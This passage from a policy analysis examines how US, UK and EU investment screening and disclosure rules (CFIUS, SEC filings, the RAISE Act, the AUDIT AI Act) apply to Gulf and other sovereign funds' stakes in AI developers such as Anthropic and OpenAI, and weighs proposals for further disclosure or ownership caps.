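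In its *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* analysis, the law firm Wiley counted 347 filings in 2025, made up of 140 declarations and 207 notices. Of the declarations, 51 were mandatory. CFIUS attached conditions of some kind to 25 of the notices, and the president prohibited two deals. Parties abandoned seven others because CFIUS could not find conditions that would work or because they rejected the conditions it proposed. Outright bans are rare, but counting only bans would understate the committee's power.

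CFIUS can also review a deal within its jurisdiction that nobody filed, even after the deal has closed, so a cautious investor may file when it doesn't have to.

The law requires CFIUS to keep filings confidential, including the fact that a filing exists. The public therefore can't tell whether MGX, GIC or QIA ever filed for a stake in an AI developer. CFIUS does publish totals by country. Between 2023 and 2025, investors from the UAE submitted 61 notices, compared with 43 from Singapore, 10 from Saudi Arabia and 5 from Qatar. These totals include private investors as well as state funds and cover every industry, so they can't be used to determine whether a fund filed for a particular stake.

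### Cerebras and G42

The best-documented case of this kind is Cerebras, a Californian company that makes very large AI chips that compete with Nvidia's. G42, the Abu Dhabi company that Sheikh Tahnoon chairs, already owned less than 5 percent of it. When Cerebras filed to go public on September 30, 2024, it disclosed that G42 had accounted for 83 percent of its revenue in 2023 and 87 percent in the first half of 2024. G42 had also agreed to buy another $335 million of Cerebras shares by April 2025.

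The shares were originally going to carry votes, and the two companies had given CFIUS a voluntary notice of the sale. They then changed the agreement to give G42 only non-voting shares. In their view, this took the deal outside CFIUS's jurisdiction, and they asked to withdraw the notice.

But once CFIUS has accepted a notice, the parties need its approval to withdraw. The committee did not quickly agree that the matter was over, and in October Cerebras postponed its listing while the case was still open. American officials had reason to scrutinize G42 because of its earlier ties to China.

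On March 31, 2025, Cerebras announced that CFIUS had cleared the sale, six months after the listing documents appeared. The normal timetable allows 105 days for a review, an investigation and a presidential decision. Companies often get more time by withdrawing a notice and filing it again, as happened with 51 of the 61 notices withdrawn in 2025. In this case, neither the full sequence of filings nor any conditions CFIUS may have attached are public.

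Clearance came too late for Cerebras's planned listing. The company withdrew its application in October 2025, a few days after raising $1.1 billion privately. The review wasn't the only reason, because investors were also uneasy that nearly all of the company's revenue came from one customer. Still, a company about to go public has good reason to avoid an investor whose stake might delay the listing by six months, even if eventual approval is likely.

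### Rain AI and Prosperity7

In November 2023, Bloomberg reported that the Biden administration had forced another Gulf investor, Saudi Aramco's venture fund Prosperity7, to sell its shares in an American chip company after a CFIUS review. The company, Rain AI, was a start-up designing chips modelled on the brain, and Prosperity7 had led its $25 million funding round in early 2022. Grep VC, a Silicon Valley investment firm, bought the shares.

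Sam Altman had personally invested in Rain, and WIRED reported that OpenAI had signed a non-binding agreement in 2019 to buy $51 million of its chips. The review therefore affected a possible supplier to OpenAI, although OpenAI wasn't selling shares to the Saudis.

CFIUS has never published its reasons, and the rights that came with Prosperity7's shares aren't public. As lead investor in a small company, the fund may well have had a board seat or access to technical information, which would have made this a covered investment. Officials may also have worried about Saudi Arabia's dealings with China, but that is a guess. If Bloomberg's report is right, the case shows that a state-linked investor can lose a minority stake well over a year after paying for it.

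Different administrations decided the two cases, and G42 had given up its voting rights while Prosperity7 may have kept substantial rights. The outcomes therefore do not show that CFIUS prefers Abu Dhabi to Riyadh.

### Whether removing the votes removes the risk

Cerebras and G42 argued, in effect, that an investor without votes poses too little risk to need CFIUS review. Several parts of the regulations support this argument. The 25 percent filing rule counts only votes, and an investor that irrevocably promises to stay passive can own 20 percent of a company without controlling it. If G42 had no votes, had no board seat and received no technical information as a shareholder, it is hard to see which rule would have covered the sale.

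CFIUS's test for a covered investment depends very little on votes. It covers a say in decisions "other than through voting of shares", so giving up voting rights does not affect whether an investment is covered. CFIUS can review an investor that has non-voting shares and an observer's seat, but not one that has only 2 percent of the votes. This seems right, because an observer learns the company's plans, while 2 percent of the votes at Anthropic could not change the outcome of any decision.

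The larger problem with the Cerebras argument is that G42's influence came from its orders. A customer that supplies 87 percent of a company's revenue can reach its chief executive at any time and ask for a design change or faster delivery, which the company could hardly refuse. G42 would have had this power without owning any shares, and kept it after giving up its voting rights.

Someone defending the clearance could say that this isn't CFIUS's job, and I think they would mostly be right.

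A licence requirement on the chips that Cerebras ships to Abu Dhabi addresses G42's role as a customer far more directly than a review of its shares does. But this also means that the change to non-voting shares did little for national security, because it removed G42's voting rights, the weakest of its ties to the company, without affecting its chip purchases, which are the strongest.

Non-voting shares may also gain votes when the holder sells them, as Anthropic's generally do. The original investor gains no votes, but a reviewer who relied on the shares being non-voting would need to know who might buy them.

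### The fast track for trusted investors

The Treasury is developing the Known Investor Program to deliver the faster reviews that the America First Investment Policy promised. Under the programme, a fund gives CFIUS detailed information about itself before it has a deal to file. CFIUS has been running a pilot with some of its most frequent filers since May 2025, and asked for public comments in February 2026. The programme was still a pilot in September, when a Treasury official said he expected it to launch early in 2027 (Fitzgerald, 2026, *US expects to introduce fast-track foreign investment next year, official says*).

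Under the proposed terms, an investor would need to have submitted at least three deals in the previous three years and expect to submit another within a year, according to Simpson Thacher's *Treasury Advances CFIUS Known Investor Program and Requests Public Input* (2026). Hughes Hubbard's *CFIUS Seeks Public Input on Proposed Known Investor Program* also lists a clean compliance record and limited ties to adversary countries as requirements. The limit on ties could be a problem for Abu Dhabi if officials look beyond MGX to its chairman's other interests, which include a fund with shares in the Chinese developer MiniMax.

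Supporters say the programme would make competition fairer. An American bidder doesn't need CFIUS's approval, so a seller in a hurry may prefer it to a foreign fund that offers the same price. Simpson Thacher thinks advance vetting could reduce the foreign fund's disadvantage. It would also let officials spend more time on riskier buyers.

Daniel Swift and Susan Soh of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, support that aim but argue in *Strengthening Transparency, Eligibility, and Jurisdictional Scope in Foreign Investment Reviews* (2026) that the programme misses the main problem, which is hidden ownership. They say an adversary who buys through an American shell company won't volunteer to fill in a questionnaire. Their best example is Canyon Bridge, a Silicon Valley firm that offered $1.3 billion for the chipmaker Lattice in 2016. The money came from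 the Chinese state, and President Trump blocked the deal the next year.

The example is weaker evidence against the programme than they suggest, because CFIUS reviewed the deal and the president stopped it. But they are right that vetting Singapore's GIC more quickly does nothing to uncover a buyer who pretends to be American. CSIS's *Foreign Investment Attraction and CFIUS* raises a related worry, that an adversary could gain access through an investor from a friendly country.

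The law firm Freshfields says that CFIUS's fast-track pilot "resembles political theater" in its current form, although it thinks the programme could become a real improvement. The 2025 figures partly support the criticism. CFIUS cleared 67 percent of deals within the first 30 or 45 days, not counting government shutdowns, so a fast track can help only the remaining third, many of which take longer because they are difficult.

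The programme may hardly matter for stakes in AI developers. CFIUS says the programme won't change which deals the committee can review, and a truly passive stake faces no review for it to speed up. It would be most useful to a fund that wanted a board seat or was buying a whole data centre company, as MGX and its partners did with Aligned. A fund that builds a data centre business from scratch generally needs no approval, a gap that Swift and Soh want Congress to close.

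### Britain and the European Union

Britain's National Security and Investment Act, in force since January 2022, has a higher threshold for compulsory filing than the American rule on critical technology. A buyer must notify the government before its holding rises above 25 percent of the shares or votes in a company that works in one of 17 sensitive fields. AI is one of them, but the original regulations covered only certain uses, such as identifying people, advanced robotics and cyber security. A deal that needed approval and didn't get it is legally void, a harsher penalty than an American fine.

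Ministers can still call in a deal for a stake below 25 percent if it gives the buyer "material influence" over a company's policy. In January 2024 they used this power on e&, a state-controlled telecoms company that is also Emirati, which owned 14.6 percent of Vodafone and had signed an agreement that gave it a board seat. The government allowed the arrangement but required Vodafone to set up a committee to oversee work that affects national security. A British AI company that gave MGX a similar stake and seat could expect similar treatment. MGX's stake in London-based Isomorphic Labs would need approval only if it exceeded 25 percent and the company's work fell within the listed uses.

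The Act applies to both British and foreign buyers and has no separate threshold for governments. Ministers look at who controls the buyer and whether it has ties to a hostile state. They can also review the purchase or licensing of assets such as source code, so they could in principle stop a fund from licensing a model even if the fund bought no shares. In the United States, such a licence would fall under export controls.

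In the EU, national governments make the final decision on foreign investments, and an EU regulation coordinates their screening. The 2019 version let countries choose whether to screen. In December 2025, negotiators agreed on a revision that requires every member country to have a screening system and to cover a minimum list of fields, including AI, quantum technology and semiconductors. It also covers purchases by foreign-controlled European companies. Countries get 18 months to prepare once the revision enters into force, so the new requirements can't apply before the second half of 2027.

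The EU sets no common ownership threshold for screening foreign investment. Its rules cover investments that create a lasting link and let the investor take an effective part in running or controlling a company, so they exclude purely financial holdings. The French threshold matters more for Mistral. An investor from outside Europe needs approval to pass 25 percent of the votes in a French company in a sensitive sector, or 10 percent if the company is listed, so MGX could buy 2 percent of Mistral without approval.

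| | United States | Britain | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the buyer must file | Any covered investment in critical technology that needs an export licence; 25 percent of votes for government investors | Above 25 percent of shares or votes in a listed field | Each country decides; 25 percent in France, or 10 percent if listed |
| Smaller stakes officials can review | Those with a seat, technical information or a part in decisions | Those with material influence | Depends on the country |
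| Extra rules for state investors | A filing rule that no AI stake comes near | None; officials consider the buyer's ties | State control or funding counts as a risk factor |

European officials may treat a foreign government's control or heavy funding of a buyer as a sign of risk. Under a separate EU law on foreign subsidies, the Commission can also examine whether state money gave the buyer an unfair advantage. In 2024 it required e& to give up an unlimited guarantee from the UAE before buying part of the Czech telecoms group PPF. The law's merger rules apply when a buyer takes control of a large business, so a Gulf fund with one or two percent of an AI developer wouldn't have to notify the Commission under them.

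## What companies and funds must disclose, and what further rules are proposed

A state fund can own 2 percent of a leading American AI company without the public learning the size of its stake. A stock market listing only partly changes this. Most American disclosure rules start at 5 percent, and 5 percent of Anthropic's voting shares cost about $39 billion at the offer price. The main exception is a quarterly report that large investors file on their listed American shares. The first reports to cover Anthropic are due in February 2027.

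### From a private round to a listing

The public's first source on who invested in Anthropic's May 2026 round was the press release, which GIC (2026) republished. It names only the co-leads and investors described as "significant". That word has no legal meaning here, so a company can leave out any investor it likes, including a state fund.

A company that raises money privately usually also files a short notice called Form D with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American securities regulator, within 15 days of the first sale. The company reports the amount raised, the number of investors and the names of its directors and executives, but it doesn't have to name the investors. xAI's Form D for its December 2024 round reported $6 billion from 97 investors, each of whom put in at least $77,593. The public learned that MGX and the Qatari and Omani funds had taken part only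 because xAI announced it.

Some companies avoid Form D by relying on a different legal exemption. In late May, IPO Monitor's anonymous tracking page *Anthropic, PBC* (2026) showed no SEC filings by Anthropic itself, only Form D notices from 16 vehicles that held its shares for other people. If that is right, the notices were a poor guide to who had invested.

Commercial lists of shareholders aren't much better. Nasdaq Private Market's *Anthropic Stock* lists the Qatar Investment Authority and Temasek as investors, but also Sam Bankman-Fried, whose bankrupt exchange, FTX, sold its Anthropic shares in 2024. The list seems to include past as well as present investors.

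Corporate investors are easier to track than sovereign funds because listed companies must account for their investments to public shareholders, which sovereign funds don't have. For example, Amazon's accounts for January to September 2026 show a $62.9 billion gain on its stakes in private companies, chiefly Anthropic (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*).

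On June 1, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft of its listing documents to the SEC. It had not yet set the price or number of shares. The public could not read the filing until October 26, almost five months later.

The final prospectus must name anyone who owns more than 5 percent of a class of voting shares. It must also describe those holders' significant recent dealings with the company, which normally means listing what they bought in each funding round. It also names existing owners who sell shares in the offering, however small their stakes.

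No state fund is known to be listed as a 5 percent holder in Anthropic's final prospectus. Zinner and Lichtenberg report two large outside holders from it, Amazon and Google, whose shares have no votes. A smaller fund may be easier to find in the exhibits. Rijo found an investors' rights agreement among them, and such agreements usually include a schedule of the investors who signed. But the SEC lets companies omit schedules that aren't material.

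Once a company's shares begin trading, its large investors must report too. Anyone who acquires more than 5 percent of a listed class of voting shares must file a Schedule 13D within five business days, explaining where the money came from, what the investor plans to do and what agreements it has about the shares. Investors who don't intend to influence control of the company can file a shorter form, Schedule 13G. Those that already owned more than 5 percent of Anthropic's voting shares when it listed have until mid-February 2027 to file.

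Saudi Arabia's PIF has used Schedule 13D to report its majority stake in the electric-car maker Lucid and its right to nominate directors. But funds that belong to one government don't automatically count as one holder, because the 5 percent test depends on who decides how to vote or sell the shares. If MGX and the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority made their decisions separately, each could own 4 percent of Anthropic's voting shares without filing.

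The quarterly report, Form 13F, has no percentage threshold. An investment manager that controls at least $100 million of listed American shares must report nearly every such holding, with the number of shares, within 45 days of the end of the quarter. PIF, Mubadala, Temasek and Norway's central bank have all filed these reports. Uber went public in May 2019, and by early 2020 PIF reported about 73 million Uber shares, most of which it had bought when the company was private. AsianInvestor's *PIF concentrates US equities in SpaceX as AustralianSuper confronts AI shifts* (2026) is probably based on PIF's reports.

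A manager that first reaches $100 million during 2026 must report its end-of-December holdings on Form 13F. If MGX manages its own Anthropic and SpaceX shares and is subject to SEC rules, the public should learn by mid-February 2027 how many it owns. The form doesn't cover stakes in private companies such as OpenAI. It also lists shares that an outside manager handles for a fund under the manager's name, so it wouldn't reveal any Saudi money in Coatue's funds.

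### How large a stake just under 5 percent could be

Before Anthropic listed, its valuations in headlines varied from $968 billion to $1.405 trillion, although they were based on the same price range. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *How to Read an AI Headline*, traced the difference to shares that Anthropic had not yet issued, which the higher valuations included. The SEC's 5 percent test counts issued shares, plus any unissued shares that the investor itself could obtain within 60 days.

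Lichtenberg reports that Amazon's 1.94 billion shares made up 14.6 percent of Anthropic, which implies about 13.25 billion issued shares. The underwriters then bought another 147 million, according to Anthropic, bringing the total to about 13.4 billion. Five percent of that total would be 670 million shares, worth about $56 billion at $83 each.

But the 5 percent test applies to voting shares, which lowers the figure. Amazon and Google together own 3.71 billion non-voting Class N shares, and the other buyers in November's private sale own at least 190 million more. That leaves at most 9.5 billion Class A shares. Five percent of those is 475 million shares, worth about $39 billion, or four fifths of the money in MGX's Fund I. A fund could own just under that many voting shares in Anthropic without appearing in the holders' table or filing a Schedule 13D or 13G.

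MGX almost certainly owns less than that. At the first day's close of $97.17, 475 million shares would have been worth about $46 billion. To have gained $20 billion on them, MGX would have had to pay about $26 billion, or about $55 a share. A purchase that large is hard to fit into funding rounds with dozens of other investors, and MGX's spokesperson had described its average entry price as attractive.

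### What remains unknown about OpenAI

In June, OpenAI filed confidentially for a public listing and said of the timing that "it may be a while", according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. If the listing goes ahead, OpenAI must publish the earlier drafts of its filing along with the final version, so readers can see what changed.

Until then, nobody outside OpenAI and its investors can say how much of the company MGX owns, who supplied the $11 billion that arrived in November, or what rights came with the money. A prospectus may not disclose MGX's stake either, since at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, a 5 percent stake in OpenAI would be worth $62.5 billion, several times what press reports suggest the Emirati funds have invested. The exact number of MGX's shares would probably become public only in a Form 13F filed after the listing.

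### The funds' own code

In 2008, American and European politicians worried that sovereign funds would buy companies for political reasons. That March, the US Treasury agreed with Abu Dhabi and Singapore that the two governments' funds would invest on commercial grounds, not to advance geopolitical goals. In October, a group of funds published 24 voluntary practices, known as the Santiago Principles after the city where they agreed on the text. An Abu Dhabi finance official and a senior International Monetary Fund official led the work.

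Under Principle 19, the most relevant to AI, a fund should aim for the best financial return for the risk it takes. If it also has other aims, it should set them out in its investment policy and make them public. A strategic fund can therefore follow the code as long as it discloses its strategic aims. MGX has been fairly open about wanting to build Abu Dhabi's position in AI.

Under the twentieth principle, a fund should not seek or exploit privileged information or improper government influence when it competes with private investors. This is harder to reconcile with Sheikh Tahnoon's two roles, as chairman of MGX and as national security adviser. The code has no regulator or penalties.

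The code also doesn't require funds to publish individual holdings. Norway's fund publishes all of its holdings, and Temasek publishes its percentage stakes in its major companies. GIC and the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority publish long-term returns and a breakdown by type of asset, but not their total size.

Ratings based on what funds publish can make the funds look more open about particular deals than they are. The consultancy Global SWF scores funds on 25 questions about governance, sustainability and resilience. It gave PIF 96 percent in 2024 and 100 percent in 2025. Yet the total size of PIF's indirect holdings in AI developers is unknown.

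### Companies with security clearances

Before the government clears a company to work with classified information, the company must report any foreign person or body that directly or indirectly owns 5 percent or more of any class of its shares. This rule is stricter than the SEC's 5 percent test because it also counts non-voting shares.

The company must also report foreign directors, foreign debts, contracts with foreigners, and any foreign customer that provides at least 5 percent of its revenue. If Cerebras applied for a clearance while G42 supplied 87 percent of its revenue, it would have to report that revenue even if G42 owned no shares.

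The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency then sets requirements according to the risk. If a foreign investor has a minority stake and no right to a board seat, a board resolution denying it access to classified information is usually enough. If the investor has a right to a seat but no control, the company needs a security control agreement, under which cleared American directors oversee the protection of classified information. A foreign owner with control can accept a stricter agreement or transfer most of its voting power to cleared American citizens. The government can suspend the clearance of a company that refuses these terms or breaks them.

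SpaceX launches American spy satellites, so it has to follow these rules. Its Gulf shareholders' stakes are probably below the reporting threshold. Humain's $3 billion investment in xAI, for instance, became a stake of only about 0.25 percent in SpaceX.

Congress told the Pentagon in 2019 to ask similar questions of companies with unclassified contracts above $5 million, but mostly exempted commercial products. The Pentagon did not issue an instruction on this until 2024. An AI company that sells the military the same chatbot it sells other customers could be exempt.

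The clearance rules are a useful model because officials consider customers, lenders and board seats together, and can choose a remedy short of forcing a sale. But companies give their answers only to the government, and most state stakes in AI companies would still fall below the 5 percent threshold.

### New York's ownership questions

New York's RAISE Act, a safety law for developers of the most capable AI models, also includes an ownership rule. The governor signed an amended version of the act in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. From January 1, 2027, a large developer will need a current disclosure statement to develop or operate a frontier model in the state.

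The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) requires private developers to list everyone who beneficially owns at least 5 percent of the company or did so in the previous five years, while listed developers only have to list owners of 50 percent or more. Developers must renew this disclosure every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model changes or the information changes materially.

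OpenAI will therefore have to list its foundation and Microsoft, assuming this year's funding rounds have not reduced either's stake below 5 percent. It probably won't have to list MGX. When MGX first invested, in October 2024, all the investors in that round together bought only 4.2 percent of the company.

Anthropic went public six weeks before the rule takes effect and may not have to name anyone. The founders' company has 50.1 percent of the general vote, but its share carries no right to profits, and it is unclear from the section whether votes alone count as an "interest". If Anthropic had stayed private until January, it would have had to name Amazon and Google.

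A foreign government's 4 percent stake in a listed company falls outside both the New York rule and the SEC's 5 percent rules. The higher threshold for listed companies makes some sense if lawmakers assumed that SEC filings already covered smaller owners.

It is also unclear how much the public will see. A new state office must publish a list of the developers that have filed, without their contact details, but the law doesn't expressly require it to publish their owners. A developer that fails to file, or to correct a false statement, faces a penalty of $1,000 a day. OpenAI's reported revenue is about $1,000 a second.

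The table shows that the thresholds vary widely across these rules. It also includes the federal lobbying registration, kept by the Clerk of the House of Representatives, on which lobbyists must name any foreign owner with a stake of at least 20 percent in their client.

| Rule now in law | Who reports | Threshold | Value at Anthropic's offer price | Open to the public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form D | The company | Buyers' names not required | Not applicable | Yes |
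| Prospectus | The company | Over 5 percent of a voting class | About $39 billion | Yes |
| Schedules 13D and 13G | The investor | Over 5 percent of a listed voting class | About $39 billion | Yes |
| Form 13F | The investment manager | $100 million of listed American shares in total | No minimum percentage | Yes |
| Security clearance | The company | 5 percent of any class | About $39 billion of Class A | No |
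| RAISE Act, private company | The company | 5 percent | Not applicable since the listing | Unclear |
| RAISE Act, listed company | The company | 50 percent | About $556 billion | Unclear |
| Lobbying registration | The lobbyist | 20 percent | About $222 billion | Yes |

### The AUDIT AI Act

On November 19, the day Anthropic began trading, four members of the Senate Banking Committee introduced the AUDIT AI Act. The sponsors are Democrats Mark Warner and Angela Alsobrooks and Republicans John Kennedy and Mike Rounds. The act would give the SEC 180 days to write the rules (Faisal, 2026, *Four Senators Want Public Companies to Show Investors the Debt and Deals*).

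Listed companies outside finance would have to identify the joint ventures, separate legal entities and debts through which they pay for AI. They would also have to publish any AI governance policy they have. Companies with a lot at stake in AI would add to their annual reports a standard section on risks, including reliance on foreign AI models. The reported provisions don't mention foreign shareholders or require a company to name its own owners.

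The bill could still make public some state investors' stakes in data centres. According to IANS's *US senators seek greater disclosure of AI financing risks* (2026), the SEC could require companies to disclose ownership stakes and major counterparties in their AI infrastructure ventures. Oracle, which is listed, might then have to disclose MGX's stake in Stargate. OpenAI would not have to make such disclosures until it listed, but Oracle's filings could reveal something about OpenAI's partners.

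Robert Jackson, a former SEC commissioner who supports the bill, argued that investors "deserve to know who is behind" the changes AI will bring. For shareholders to learn this, the bill would need another clause, such as one requiring companies to name every state-linked investor they know of. Warner hopes to advance the bill after passing AI safety legislation, but it will lapse when this Congress ends in January unless both chambers pass it first. If it lapses, he could reintroduce it.

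A separate Senate measure from September would have the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforce disclosure rules for some AI companies (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*). The FTC handles consumer protection and competition, so foreign shareholders would be an unusual subject for it. The SEC is also examining what AI companies tell investors, according to EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (2026). The SEC can punish misleading statements under existing law, but a company usually doesn't break that law by not mentioning a 2 percent shareholder.

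### Ideas that go further

Most of the other proposals are based on existing rules in other industries or countries. None of them is in any known American bill about AI companies' shareholders.

| Proposal | Existing model | What it would reveal or forbid | Would it reach a 2 percent state stake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public register of beneficial owners | Britain's company register | Owners' names | Only with a threshold well below 25 percent |
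| Publication of investors' side agreements | Schedule 13D | Seats, vetoes and access to information | Yes, if it had no size threshold |
| Ownership cap | American airlines and broadcasters | Stakes above a set size | Only if set below 2 percent |
| Confidential reports | Security clearance rules | Names and rights, to officials only | Yes, with a lower threshold |

Anti-corruption groups such as Transparency International have long campaigned for public registers of beneficial owners. The United States created a register in 2021, but it was closed to the public and covered only people who controlled a company or owned at least 25 percent. It also exempted most large businesses, and in March 2025 the Treasury excused all American companies from reporting. Britain's register is public, but its ownership threshold is also more than 25 percent, so neither register would have listed a state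 fund with 2 percent of an AI company.

An ownership register for AI companies would need a much lower threshold for governments, since even 0.1 percent of Anthropic is worth about $1.1 billion. The usual objection is privacy, which the EU's highest court relied on in 2022 when it struck down the public's general right to search ownership registers. A government investing through its fund has a much weaker claim to privacy than a family business does. A private company could comply easily because it already knows who its direct shareholders are. Listed companies often don't know, because brokers and banks hold shares for their clients, so the fund would have to report its own stake.

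British securities rules are a simpler option. Investors in most British listed companies must report holdings from 3 percent, and the companies can ask anyone they suspect of owning shares to confirm it. A 3 percent stake in Anthropic would still be worth about $24 billion, but the power to ask about ownership would let the company find smaller state holders and publish their names.

Publishing investors' side agreements would address influence more directly than publishing the percentages they own. The writer loops wanted Anthropic to do this before its listing. A company could go further and publish a short statement for each state investor, listing any board or observer seat, veto, information rights and linked business contracts. A statement that the investor had none of these would also be useful, because regulators and shareholders could then hold the company to its claim that the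 investment is "purely financial".

Commercial secrecy is a decent reason to hide chip prices or revenue targets, which Anthropic redacted in its exhibits, but a poor one for hiding whether a government has a board observer. Anthropic's prospectus already discloses that Amazon, Google and Microsoft are its investors, customers, distributors and competitors, and that cloud providers can see some of its pricing. A similar paragraph about MGX would reveal nothing more sensitive.

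Making disclosure compulsory could be legally difficult. In 2023 the SEC adopted rules that required private investment funds to disclose the special terms they gave favoured investors, and banned some of those terms. A federal appeals court threw out the rules the next year because it found that Congress had not given the SEC the power to make them. The rules covered investors in funds rather than shareholders in companies, but the SEC would probably want a new law before it tried something similar with private AI developers.

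Unlike disclosure rules, an ownership cap would forbid large stakes. American law limits foreigners to 20 percent of a company that holds a broadcasting licence, or 25 percent of its parent unless regulators allow more, and bars foreign governments from holding licences. Foreigners can hold at most 25 percent of the votes in an American airline. Caps this high would change nothing at Anthropic or OpenAI.

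A lower cap that barred any state investor from owning more than 1 percent of Anthropic's issued shares would force MGX to sell at least 72 million shares, worth about $6 billion at the offer price. The cap might not reduce new investment in the company much, because 1 percent of Anthropic was worth $9.65 billion in the May round, probably more than any single state fund put in. Forcing funds to sell shares they had bought legally would do more harm, because it would make other foreign investors wary. Applying the cap only to new purchases would avoid this, but would let MGX keep its present stake.

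Companies can also set their own ownership limits. In 2017 state-owned Qatar Airways wanted to buy up to 10 percent of American Airlines, well within the federal cap, but American's charter required board approval for any stake of 4.75 percent or more. American's management publicly opposed the purchase, and Qatar Airways dropped the plan within two months.

Anthropic already has contracts of this kind with its suppliers. Lichtenberg reports that Amazon can't convert its remaining notes into shares if its stake would exceed 12 percent. Amazon already owns 14.6 percent of the issued shares, so the limit is evidently calculated differently. Google's share purchase also had a threshold, with a note covering any amount above it, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). Anthropic could have asked MGX for a similar promise as a condition of selling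 it shares. It could also have covered later purchases on the stock exchange, which Anthropic can't otherwise easily stop.

Confidential reporting would answer most objections about secrecy. AI developers could tell a regulator once a year which governments own any part of them, what rights those governments have and what business the developers do with them. The form that companies with security clearances already complete could serve this purpose with few changes beyond a lower reporting threshold. Funds that already report their listed shares on Form 13F could hardly argue that a confidential version would be too burdensome.

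Confidential reports would require the public to trust the officials who read them. This is a serious weakness in the case of Abu Dhabi's stakes, because the chairman of MGX also leads the group that paid the president's family. CFIUS's confidential filings have the same weakness. Also sending the reports to senior members of both parties in Congress would reduce reliance on the administration while keeping prices and contracts private. The names of the state investors and the rights they hold could still be public, since publishing them would not show competitors how to build a better model.
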